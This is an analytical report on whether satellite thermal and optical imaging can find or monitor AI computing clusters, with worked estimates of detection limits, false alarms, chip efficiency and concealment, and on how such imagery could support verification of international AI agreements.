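These signs could also help at sites with dry coolers, where heat might otherwise be the only evidence of activity, but only if the fans are large enough. A fan one metre wide is only about three 30-centimetre pixels across, while the fans in Omaha are about 18 pixels across.

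A turning fan shows that the equipment is on but reveals little about the load. Operators may run every fan slowly when the chips are half idle, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that images do not reveal fan speed. Epoch AI says that AI sites draw less power on average than their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, but an average over many sites cannot show whether a particular one is busy today.

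### What a thermal image would add

A thermal image from the same week could show how many of the installed cooling units were working. If 90 of the 121 chillers at Colossus 2 had been warm in September 2025 and the rest cold, the warm ones could have supported at most about 150 MW at 1.65 MW each, a quarter less than the limit estimated from the photograph alone. The actual load could have been lower, because the operator might have spread a light load across all 90.

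To estimate the actual load, an analyst would need to know the airflow as well as the air's temperature. The photograph shows the area of the fan openings, and a thermal image of the surfaces around them gives a rough idea of how much the air has warmed. If the openings total 1,000 square metres and the air leaves at 4 metres per second, 10 K warmer than it entered, the equipment removes about 48 MW of heat. At 8 metres per second, it removes about 96 MW. Both cases would produce the same photograph and nearly the same thermal image, so an estimate from the two images is uncertain by a factor of two unless the fan speed is known.

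Using optical and thermal images together could also prevent mistakes that an analyst might make with only one. Epoch AI found that by February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and was relying on cooling towers. Cooling towers give a far weaker thermal signal, so the site probably looked much cooler from orbit than it had the previous summer, although its capacity had not fallen. An analyst with only thermal images might have concluded that xAI was shutting the site down. At Horinger, which also uses cooling towers, smeared fans and vapour in photographs may be better evidence of activity than heat.

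The Federation of American Scientists recommends thermal imaging of working data centres as a next step, and suggests that roofs and walls might be visible along with chillers and substations. Roofs are a poor target because so little heat leaks through them. A better test would focus on the cooling equipment at a site whose owner or utility shares hourly power readings. Researchers could use a sharp photograph, several night-time thermal images and the power drawn when each thermal image was taken to find out how the equipment's surface temperature changes with load. The photograph would have to be recent, because an old count of the chillers soon becomes useless at a fast-growing site. At Colossus 2, for example, the estimated IT power doubled between January and April 2026.

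## How small a cluster can be found in a wide search?

Analysts knew where Colossus 2 and Horinger were before they counted any cooling equipment there. Finding an unannounced site is much harder, because the analyst has to search a whole region and tell a few clusters from many other buildings. A search of ordinary photographs can probably find most sites above about 10 MW, as long as nobody is hiding them. That figure is based on one small test, and nobody appears to have published a similar test with thermal images.

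### From one address to a whole country

Epoch AI usually starts from a lead, such as the reports that pointed it to Madison County, Mississippi. The group told 404 Media that some data centres will not appear in any news, rumour or existing database, and that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. A wide search would have to find these smaller, unreported sites.

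HotSat-2 is poorly suited to this, because each scene covers only 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu. Madison County alone covers about 1,900 square kilometres and would take 120 scenes. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single complete set of images would take

9,600,000 km² ÷ 16 km² = 600,000 scenes,

even if no two scenes overlapped.

HotSat-2 also spends little time over any one country. China makes up about 1.9 per cent of the Earth's surface, so the satellite is above it for roughly 27 minutes a day. If aiming the camera and recording a scene takes 10 seconds, which is a guess, the satellite could record about 160 scenes of China a day and would need ten years to cover the whole country. If clouds covered 60 per cent of the scenes, it would need 25 years, or 50 if only the night images were useful, which is long enough for owners to build and retire several generations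 of clusters.

Landsat covers the ground much faster. Its images are about 185 km wide, so about 300 of them would cover China. But they would contain 960 million thermal pixels, and a 10 MW site with dry coolers would warm one of them by at most 0.75 K. If one pixel in 10,000 is that much warmer than its neighbours for some other reason, the search produces 96,000 false candidates. The true proportion is probably far higher, especially by day, when Landsat takes most of its images.

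A practical search would therefore start by narrowing the area. Sentinel-2's free optical images have pixels 10 metres wide, sharp enough to show where the large buildings are. If the places worth checking made up 2 per cent of China, they would fit into 12,000 HotSat-2 scenes, or somewhat more because industrial districts don't line up with scene edges. Sharp photographs of the same area would cost about $3 million at $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists quotes. Photographs of the whole country would cost $144 million, which a large government could also afford. Recognising a cluster among all the buildings in the images would be harder than paying for the images.

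### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a country has a million industrial buildings, of which 100 house AI clusters. An analyst has a test that recognises every cluster but also flags 1 per cent of the other buildings by mistake. The test produces

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

along with the 100 correct ones. Only about one flagged building in a hundred contains a cluster, even though the test is right about 99 per cent of all buildings. For half of the flagged buildings to contain clusters, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent, or one building in 10,000.

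Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a search method. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, a thesis at South Dakota State University, Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort images into categories, and chose their settings by accuracy, the share of images sorted correctly. This can work well when data centres make up a large part of the collection. But a program that labelled all of the million buildings "not a data centre" would be 99.99 per cent accurate and would never find a cluster.

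How much the false alarms matter depends on how much work the next check takes. An analyst who spends ten minutes on a sharp photograph of each flagged building could go through all 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work. Inspectors could not visit them all. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, should help find hidden AI data centres, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Analysts would have to shorten the list before inspectors visit any sites.

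An analyst can reduce the number of false alarms by looking only at new buildings. If 20,000 of the million buildings went up in the past three years, the same test produces only 200 false alarms. But this search would miss any cluster in an older building, such as a converted cryptocurrency mine.

Adding a second test also reduces false alarms. If its false-positive rate is also 1 per cent and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, and half of the buildings still on the list would contain clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten, who call images and electricity records independent sources, make this argument for combining them, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power.

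The two tests are probably only partly independent. Suppose that 300 of the false alarms are cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, which pass both tests. The second test removes nearly all the others, but about 400 false alarms remain, so only one building in five on the list contains a cluster. A thermal image would not remove the 300 either. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and that they may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, though cooling may be the key difference.

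### Clymer's classifier

The evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from *Data Center Classifier*, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and Clymer describes the smallest in his notes as a small university cluster.

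Koopmanschap and Barten do not report what images the classifier used, how many large sites it recognised, or how often it flagged an ordinary building. The number of false alarms matters most in a wide search, because a classifier could find every large site and still produce the 10,000 false alarms in the example. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 per cent, a researcher would have to test the classifier on about 300 ordinary buildings without a single false alarm. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 buildings, again without a false alarm.

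The number of large sites matters too. If a classifier recognises all n sites in a random sample, the lowest true detection rate that fits this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

0.05^(1/n).

If the classifier found 10 large sites out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, and if it found 30 out of 30, as low as 90 per cent. Missing all four small sites is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 53 per cent, so the test does not show that satellites can't find small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at about 10 MW but can't establish the smallest size a satellite could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

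The sample also appears to have contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would look the same whether the classifier began to fail at 9 MW or at 4 MW. Researchers can only test a classifier on known sites. These are likely to be larger and more conspicuous than the sites a wide search is meant to find, so the detection rate in a real search could be lower.

The 10 MW figure is best read as a rough limit for optical images. Koopmanschap and Barten explain Clymer's result by the type and size of the cooling equipment, which an ordinary photograph shows, and nothing in their account suggests that he used thermal images. They put visual and infrared satellites in one category, so readers could mistake the result for evidence about both. The corresponding figure for thermal images is unknown.

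### From 100,000 H100s to 100

In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size below which each method of finding undeclared clusters stops working. They consider clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, and assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Their argument about satellites depends on cooling equipment.

For a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual.

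A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its outdoor condensers look like those of any business with similar cooling needs. Packaged air conditioners of this kind serve 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so the cooling equipment no longer helps an analyst identify the cluster.

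The table adds the thermal signal. The last two columns are calculated from the earlier example, in which dry coolers are 15 K warmer than their surroundings and cover 500 square metres for every 10 MW.

| H100-equivalents | Heat load | Expected cooling equipment | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Warming of one Landsat pixel | HotSat-2 pixels filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | As below, on a larger scale | Yes | 7.5 K | about 400 |
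| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, water-cooled chillers | Mostly | 0.75 K | about 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder | 0.08 K | about 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor condensers | No | under 0.01 K | less than half of one |

A 1 MW cluster's signal is close to the noise of Landsat's sensor. HotSat-2 could in principle measure even the smallest cluster, because 5 square metres of equipment 15 K warmer than its surroundings would raise one pixel's reading by about 6 K, three times the expected noise. But the condenser behind a supermarket would raise it by the same amount. Below about 10 MW, the main obstacle is that a cluster's heat looks like heat from other equipment, and a sharper or more sensitive camera would not change that.

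The number of similar sites also rises quickly as the cluster gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 report by Pilz and Heim, who estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 are above 1 MW. The lower bound should be 335, because there may be only 335 above 10 MW. These figures count only data centres, but a steady load of 100 kW would also fit many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges, and the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial electricity customers.

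The change in cooling equipment at 10 MW is probably less sharp than Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Some of the largest AI sites, including Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2, have used air-cooled chillers. At the 1.65 MW per chiller estimated for Colossus 2, a 10 MW site needs six or seven chillers and a 1 MW site needs one. Six or seven large chillers beside a small building would still look odd, but smaller sites have fewer of them, so detection should become gradually less reliable as sites get smaller.

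Cooling towers, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect at a 10 MW site, also have a weak thermal signal. Their fan openings at such a site would fill little more than one HotSat-2 pixel, so a wide search that relied on heat could miss the sites that are easiest to recognise in a photograph.

### Ten megawatts of which chips?

A satellite's detection limit is an amount of equipment or heat, which can be converted to megawatts. An agreement on AI is more likely to set its limit in computing power, and computing power per megawatt changes with every generation of chips.

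Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, estimates that this Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. It projects that this ratio will rise to about 2,300 in the third quarter of 2028, with 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW.

Those averages include both old and new chips, so the difference between individual buildings is larger. The table gives the difference between each stage of the entry and the one before it, assuming that Google leaves the existing chips in place.

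| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

If the projection is right, the fifth building will have ten times as much computing power as the first and give off the same heat.

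The last two rows are speculative. In May 2026 the land for both buildings was cleared but empty, and Epoch AI expects the buildings mainly because there is room for them. It also has to estimate which chips Google will install. The power figures are uncertain too, since the cooling towers of the Google building in Omaha described earlier could remove about 210 MW of heat, far more than 79 MW of IT power would require. Errors in the power figures do not affect the last column much, because computing power per megawatt depends on the chips. A chip's useful output may also improve more slowly than its peak rate, which is what H100-equivalents measure.

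Even so, the effect on a search is large, because the same power can run very different amounts of computing. With the chips in the first building, 10 MW of IT power runs about 5,100 H100-equivalents, and with those projected for the fifth it would run 51,000. The number depends on the country as well as the date. At Huawei's Horinger site, 10 MW runs only about 4,800.

The same calculation can start from a fixed limit on computing power, here 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable.

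| Chips | IT power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | 21 MW |
| Google Omaha, first building | 20 MW |
| Google Omaha, average in 2026 | 12 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected average in 2028 | 4.4 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected fifth building | 2 MW |

The last figure is below 3.2 MW, the size of the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. Within about two years, the power needed for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore fall from a level at which the classifier found every site to one at which it found none.

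Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem and point out that better algorithms also make it worse. They reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, so regulators may have to lower the limit itself. If the necessary computing halves while computing per megawatt doubles, the site to look for needs only a quarter as much power. Spreading training over many sites would make each one smaller still.

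### Sites that someone is hiding

These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to avoid detection. Concealment would lower the detection rate at every cluster size, but no public test has measured by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end of that range would be hard to conceal. They also describe the question as under-investigated. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser judged in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026) that thermal detection of submerged sites is unlikely outside shallow, calm water.

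Sales records give a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster without relying on images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and they take this number as the approximate limit. This limit is loose because analysts can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

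Many chips have certainly escaped official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000, or 660 clusters of 1,000. But many of the smuggled chips may be in ordinary data centres whose locations are public.

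A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the forecasting group's estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project starting a year before an agreement could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate comes from modelling, not from a test of what satellites can detect.

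Concealment matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose analysts put the chance that a country has a secret cluster at 20 per cent before the search. If the search would find such a cluster nine times out of ten, an empty result lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If concealment cuts the detection rate to three in ten, an empty result lowers the chance only to 15 per cent.

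## What can overhead imaging contribute to checking an agreement on AI?

A state could cheat on an agreement on AI by doing forbidden work in its declared data centres or by running undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into these two problems. Satellites help mostly with finding undeclared sites, because their images cannot show what model a chip is training. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence comes from proposals and from experience with nuclear weapons. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellites, but they differ on how much satellites can do.

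### Where the optimism comes from

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) give the most hopeful assessment. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, they call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centres because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat, which is difficult to mask. For this they cite *Waste heat recoveries in data centers* by Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2023), a review of ways to use that heat.

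The review supports only half of the claim. It shows that data centres produced a lot of heat in 2016, about 56 terawatt-hours, or an average of 6.4 gigawatts. But its stated subject is supplying heating, cooling and electricity, and its aims don't include detection from the air or from space.

The review by Yuan and colleagues suggests that an owner could mask the heat. It describes Stockholm Data Parks, a Swedish project that uses data centre heat to warm 2,500 flats. If each flat needs 5 kW on a cold day, together they would take 12.5 MW, which is more heat than 10,000 busy H100s and their servers give off. The review also mentions a data centre at Uspenski Cathedral in Helsinki that heats nearby homes. It occupies an old air-raid shelter under the cathedral, so the data centre and most of its heat would be hard to find from above. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction and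 pumping heat into a large body of water as ways to evade detection.

Scher and Thiergart cite only one earlier work for their high feasibility rating, the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so the rating is not a fully independent second opinion. "High" means that they know of no major technical hurdle, and all their ratings assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them. HotSat-2 now takes such images, which supports the rating as a judgment that the technology exists, but the rating is not evidence that the images would reveal a hidden cluster.

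*Verifying International Agreements on AI* places satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods, which its authors consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. They still see an indirect benefit, because hiding a data centre from satellites creates potential witnesses, even if the satellites never find the site. A state that builds one underwater, for example, may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and someone there could talk. Building underground is less unusual but also costs more and involves more people.

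In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view. They expect satellites and other intelligence to show the "broad shape" of a state's activities, such as its investments in computing and power. But they find these methods of limited use for checking rules on computations, because one state can't reliably learn the details of another's computing without that state's cooperation. They judge that states could not verify such rules today but probably could after five years of serious effort, mainly with equipment installed in data centres.

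### Twenty small sites instead of one

The main objection to relying on satellites is that a state can use distributed training, in which several sites train the same model and exchange results over long-distance links. Google trained its first Gemini models across more than one data centre, and researchers are reducing how much data the sites need to exchange.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, which is below the roughly 10 MW needed to recognise a site in photographs. If it used the dry coolers from the earlier example, it would warm a Landsat pixel by at most 0.45 K. Even if splitting the work raised its cost by 30 per cent, they think a state intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford it. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that splitting the work barely reduces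 efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

However, 20 sites also give the searchers 20 chances. If they find each site with probability p, and the results are independent, they find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If searchers would find a single large site nine times out of ten, splitting it into 20 helps the owner only if the chance of finding each small site falls below about 11 per cent. At 5 per cent, the searchers still have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one site, and at 1 per cent they have an 18 per cent chance. These figures probably overstate the searchers' chances, because a state would be likely to disguise all 20 sites in the same way, and a method that missed one might miss them all. Finding one site would also prove only that 5,000 chips were undeclared. Even so, the objection that an owner could split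 up a large site is weaker than it looks if each small site is still moderately likely to be found.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states should mainly track the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Data centres are a less precise target. When they wrote, more than 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks that a state would be reluctant to open. Scher and Thiergart also want states to monitor data centre construction.

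Tracking chips from the factory misses those that left before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip enters a monitored site, the search for hidden clusters has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. Old images that other states already have could be particularly useful for this search, because they would still show a cooling yard that was roofed over once negotiations began.

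### Which limits can satellites check?

How useful satellites are also depends on how much computing power an agreement allows. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals. Two of these, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require a licence above one processing speed and impose a ban above a higher one. A draft treaty by Scher and other researchers would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The table converts the limits using the H100's peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic and one kilowatt per chip.

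| Rule | Limit (operations per second) | H100s | Heat load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, draft treaty | Set in chips | 16 | 0.016 MW |
| Licence, *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ | about 50 | 0.05 MW |
| Licence, *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ | about 500 | 0.5 MW |
| Ban, *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁹ | about 5,000 | 5 MW |
| Ban, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁰ | about 50,000 | 50 MW |

Only the last limit corresponds to a heat load clearly above 10 MW. If the proposals mean 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is half as fast, the heat loads in the last four rows double, and the one for the ban in *A Narrow Path* also reaches 10 MW. Newer chips lower the heat loads. With the hardware Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth building in Omaha in 2028, a cluster at the highest limit would need only about 10 MW. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ban on the largest clusters for a few years, but they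 could not help enforce the licensing rules.

### The clause that protects satellites

Arms control treaties offer a precedent for relying on satellites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union verified some agreements without inspections, using only satellites and presumably spies. Diplomats call such methods national technical means, because each state uses its own equipment and needs no permission from the other.

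In the Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited long-range missiles, each government also promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party". In practice, this meant that neither side could attack or blind the other's satellites. The agreement's next paragraph banned deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

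Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI, modelled on the later START treaties. The ban on concealment would be the hardest to adapt. Hiding a missile silo has no civilian purpose, but a data centre owner may have good reasons to put equipment indoors, discharge heat into a lake or sell it to a heating company. An agreement would have to say which of these practices count as concealment. It could, for example, allow owners to sell heat but require them to declare the sales and report how much heat they deliver.

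The 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers, which satellites could observe, but not the number of warheads hidden inside the missiles. An AI agreement that worked the same way would limit a site's cooling or power capacity. Satellites could check such a limit fairly well, but it would allow more computing with each generation of chips unless the parties kept lowering it.

### How the nuclear inspectors use images

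The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. States declare their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors visit to check. Wasil and colleagues, citing Baker, report that the agency routinely uses satellite images to assess what states have told it and to plan these visits.

The same approach would suit declared AI sites. Suppose a state declares a site with 10,000 H100s, which should need about 15 MW. If a photograph shows 20 chillers like those at Colossus 2, each able to cool 1.65 MW, the site has cooling for 33 MW. The owner may be planning to expand, or the site may hold twice as many chips as the state declared. Before arriving, inspectors would know what to ask and which halls to visit first. A thermal image could also show whether the second ten chillers were warm.

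Baker finds that the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, partly by making it easier to investigate suspect sites, and Baker knows of no major failure of the strongest version. In that version, the agency supplements its own images with tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer about where to look.

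### From a warm site to a finding

Suppose two states have agreed to declare every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst in one state notices rows of warm rectangles beside a long building in the second state in a night image from HotSat-2. The rectangles cover about 1,000 square metres, which suggests a heat load of 20 MW if they are dry coolers. The second state has not declared the building. Suppose also that, as in the earlier search example, one in five buildings that look this suspicious contains a cluster.

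The table shows how the probability changes as evidence arrives. The percentages are assumptions chosen to compare the steps, and the calculation treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others.

| New evidence | Share of clusters that show it | Share of other suspects that show it | Probability of a cluster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first image | – | – | 20% |
| Still warm a month later | 100% | 80% | 24% |
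| Steady power use, with no cuts at peak demand | 90% | 30% | 48% |
| Purchases of AI chips or matching network equipment | 50% | 5% | 90% |

The second thermal image does little to distinguish an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre, because those also stay warm for months. A sharp photograph showing whether the site has backup generators would probably be more useful at this stage.

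Power records are more informative but harder to get, because the analyst's government needs either the utility's cooperation or spies. Wasil and colleagues also caution that energy monitoring is unproven in practice. Thermal images can help check the records. If the records show a load of 2 MW but the images show 1,000 square metres of warm coolers, the records may be false or the site may generate its own power.

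Customs and financial records can show purchases, and in this example they raise the probability the most. They would be less useful in a country that makes its own AI chips, as China does. Finding no purchase is also only weak evidence that there is no cluster, because half of the clusters in the example leave no such record.

The next step is to ask the other government about the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with a request for clarification and notes that permanent commissions, where experts from both sides discuss ambiguous findings, have helped in arms control. Suppose the other government replies that the building is a bitcoin mine. Outsiders can check the results of mining quickly and with near certainty, but they would still have to confirm that the results came from this building and not another mine. To do that, the two states could agree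 on an hour when the owner switches the machines off, then check whether the mining output falls and the coolers go cold at the same time. This is one of the few steps where a thermal image would provide evidence that documents can't.

If the answer is unconvincing, the first state can intensify its investigation and then ask for an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits at short notice. Satellites could watch the site until the inspectors arrive, in case the chips are moved. About 20,000 H100s fill 2,500 servers, which together weigh more than 300 tonnes at about 130 kg each. Photographs might show the lorries needed to move them, and a thermal image might show that the coolers went cold soon after the request. Once inside, inspectors can examine the chips directly and no longer need to rely on thermal images.

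### What a false accusation costs

An accusation based on the first image alone would be wrong four times out of five. Inspections are also limited. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, for example, allowed each side only 18 a year. If inspectors visited 18 buildings that each had a 20 per cent chance of holding a cluster, they would find three or four clusters and disturb about 14 innocent owners. If the chance were 90 per cent, they would disturb about two. At 18 inspections a year, checking all of the roughly 10,000 false alarms in the earlier search example would take more than 500 years.

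A mistake can also be expensive for the accused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would, in an extreme case, let a state demand that the other switch off its clusters during an investigation. At the $2 an hour the paper assumes elsewhere for an H100, switching off 10,000 of them would cost $480,000 a day, and switching off a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $70 million a day.

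A mistaken accusation can also do political harm. In 1998, American officials suspected that North Korea was digging tunnels at Kumchang-ri for a secret nuclear plant. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found the tunnels empty. A wrongly accused state can point to the mistake the next time someone asks for access. It also learns something about what the accuser's satellites can detect, which may help it hide a real site later.

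### Checking that a site is switched off

Thermal imaging may be better suited to the simpler task of checking whether a known site is off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, and one proposal they draw on would have inspectors continuously confirm that such hardware stays off. Inspectors would need to make the same check during a pause for an investigation.

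Checking that a known site has been powered down avoids most of the difficulties of a wide search. The analyst can compare new images with earlier ones of the same coolers, and does not have to distinguish AI computing from cryptocurrency mining. Idle servers still give off about a quarter as much heat as busy ones, so a site that has only stopped its training run should be warmer than one without power. If an owner secretly left a tenth of a 10 MW site running, a single warm cooler among the cold ones could reveal this.

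However, a thermal image shows a site at only one moment. Anyone can calculate from public orbital data when HotSat-2 will pass, so an owner could switch everything off for an hour around each pass. This would lose about 4 per cent of the site's computing time with one pass a day, or about 8 per cent with a day pass and a night pass, which is still a small loss. To prevent this, the parties would need more satellites, or meters and cameras at the site, which they would probably want anyway.

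The parties to an agreement could also borrow an idea from the 1991 START treaty, which let each side ask the other to display some of its mobile missile launchers in the open for satellites to observe. An AI agreement could let a state ask the owner of a declared site to run it at full load, at half load and then not at all during successive satellite passes, while a meter recorded the power. This would give analysts the measurements they now lack and make later images of that site much easier to interpret.

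### Who holds the images?

The best images probably belong to intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to publish them because doing so would reveal what their satellites can do. Wasil and colleagues note that classified information is a poor basis for open discussion between states. A government may therefore be convinced that another is cheating but unable to convince others.

Governments sometimes share secret images anyway. In February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's governing board satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images persuaded the board to demand an inspection, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

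Commercial satellite images are easier to share, and groups outside government can use them too. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to reveal tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite photographs as one independent layer of evidence for future AI agreements and lists Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor among the common suppliers.

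Access to commercial images depends on the companies that sell them and the governments that license those companies. In 2001, the US government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the war there, and in March 2025 it temporarily cut off the access to commercial images it had been giving Ukraine. Thermal images are especially vulnerable to such decisions. If one company refuses to sell a photograph, several others may have a similar one, and comparing their photographs also helps to expose a fake. HotSat-2's thermal images may have no commercial equivalent, in which case a state that doubted one could not get a similar image from another supplier.

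Most states have neither spy satellites nor a staff of image analysts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that these states could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China. If both joined an agreement, each would have its own reasons to catch the other violating it, and a third country could trust them to do so. This might work as long as the two remained rivals in AI, but it would fail if both decided to ignore the same violation.

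An international agency could buy images for all its members and publish its methods. The same authors think states may trust a third party more than a rival, but warn that it would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. The IAEA, for example, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. As a compromise, they propose a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. A similar office could let foreign analysts examine secret images without taking copies away, although an intelligence agency might refuse even that.
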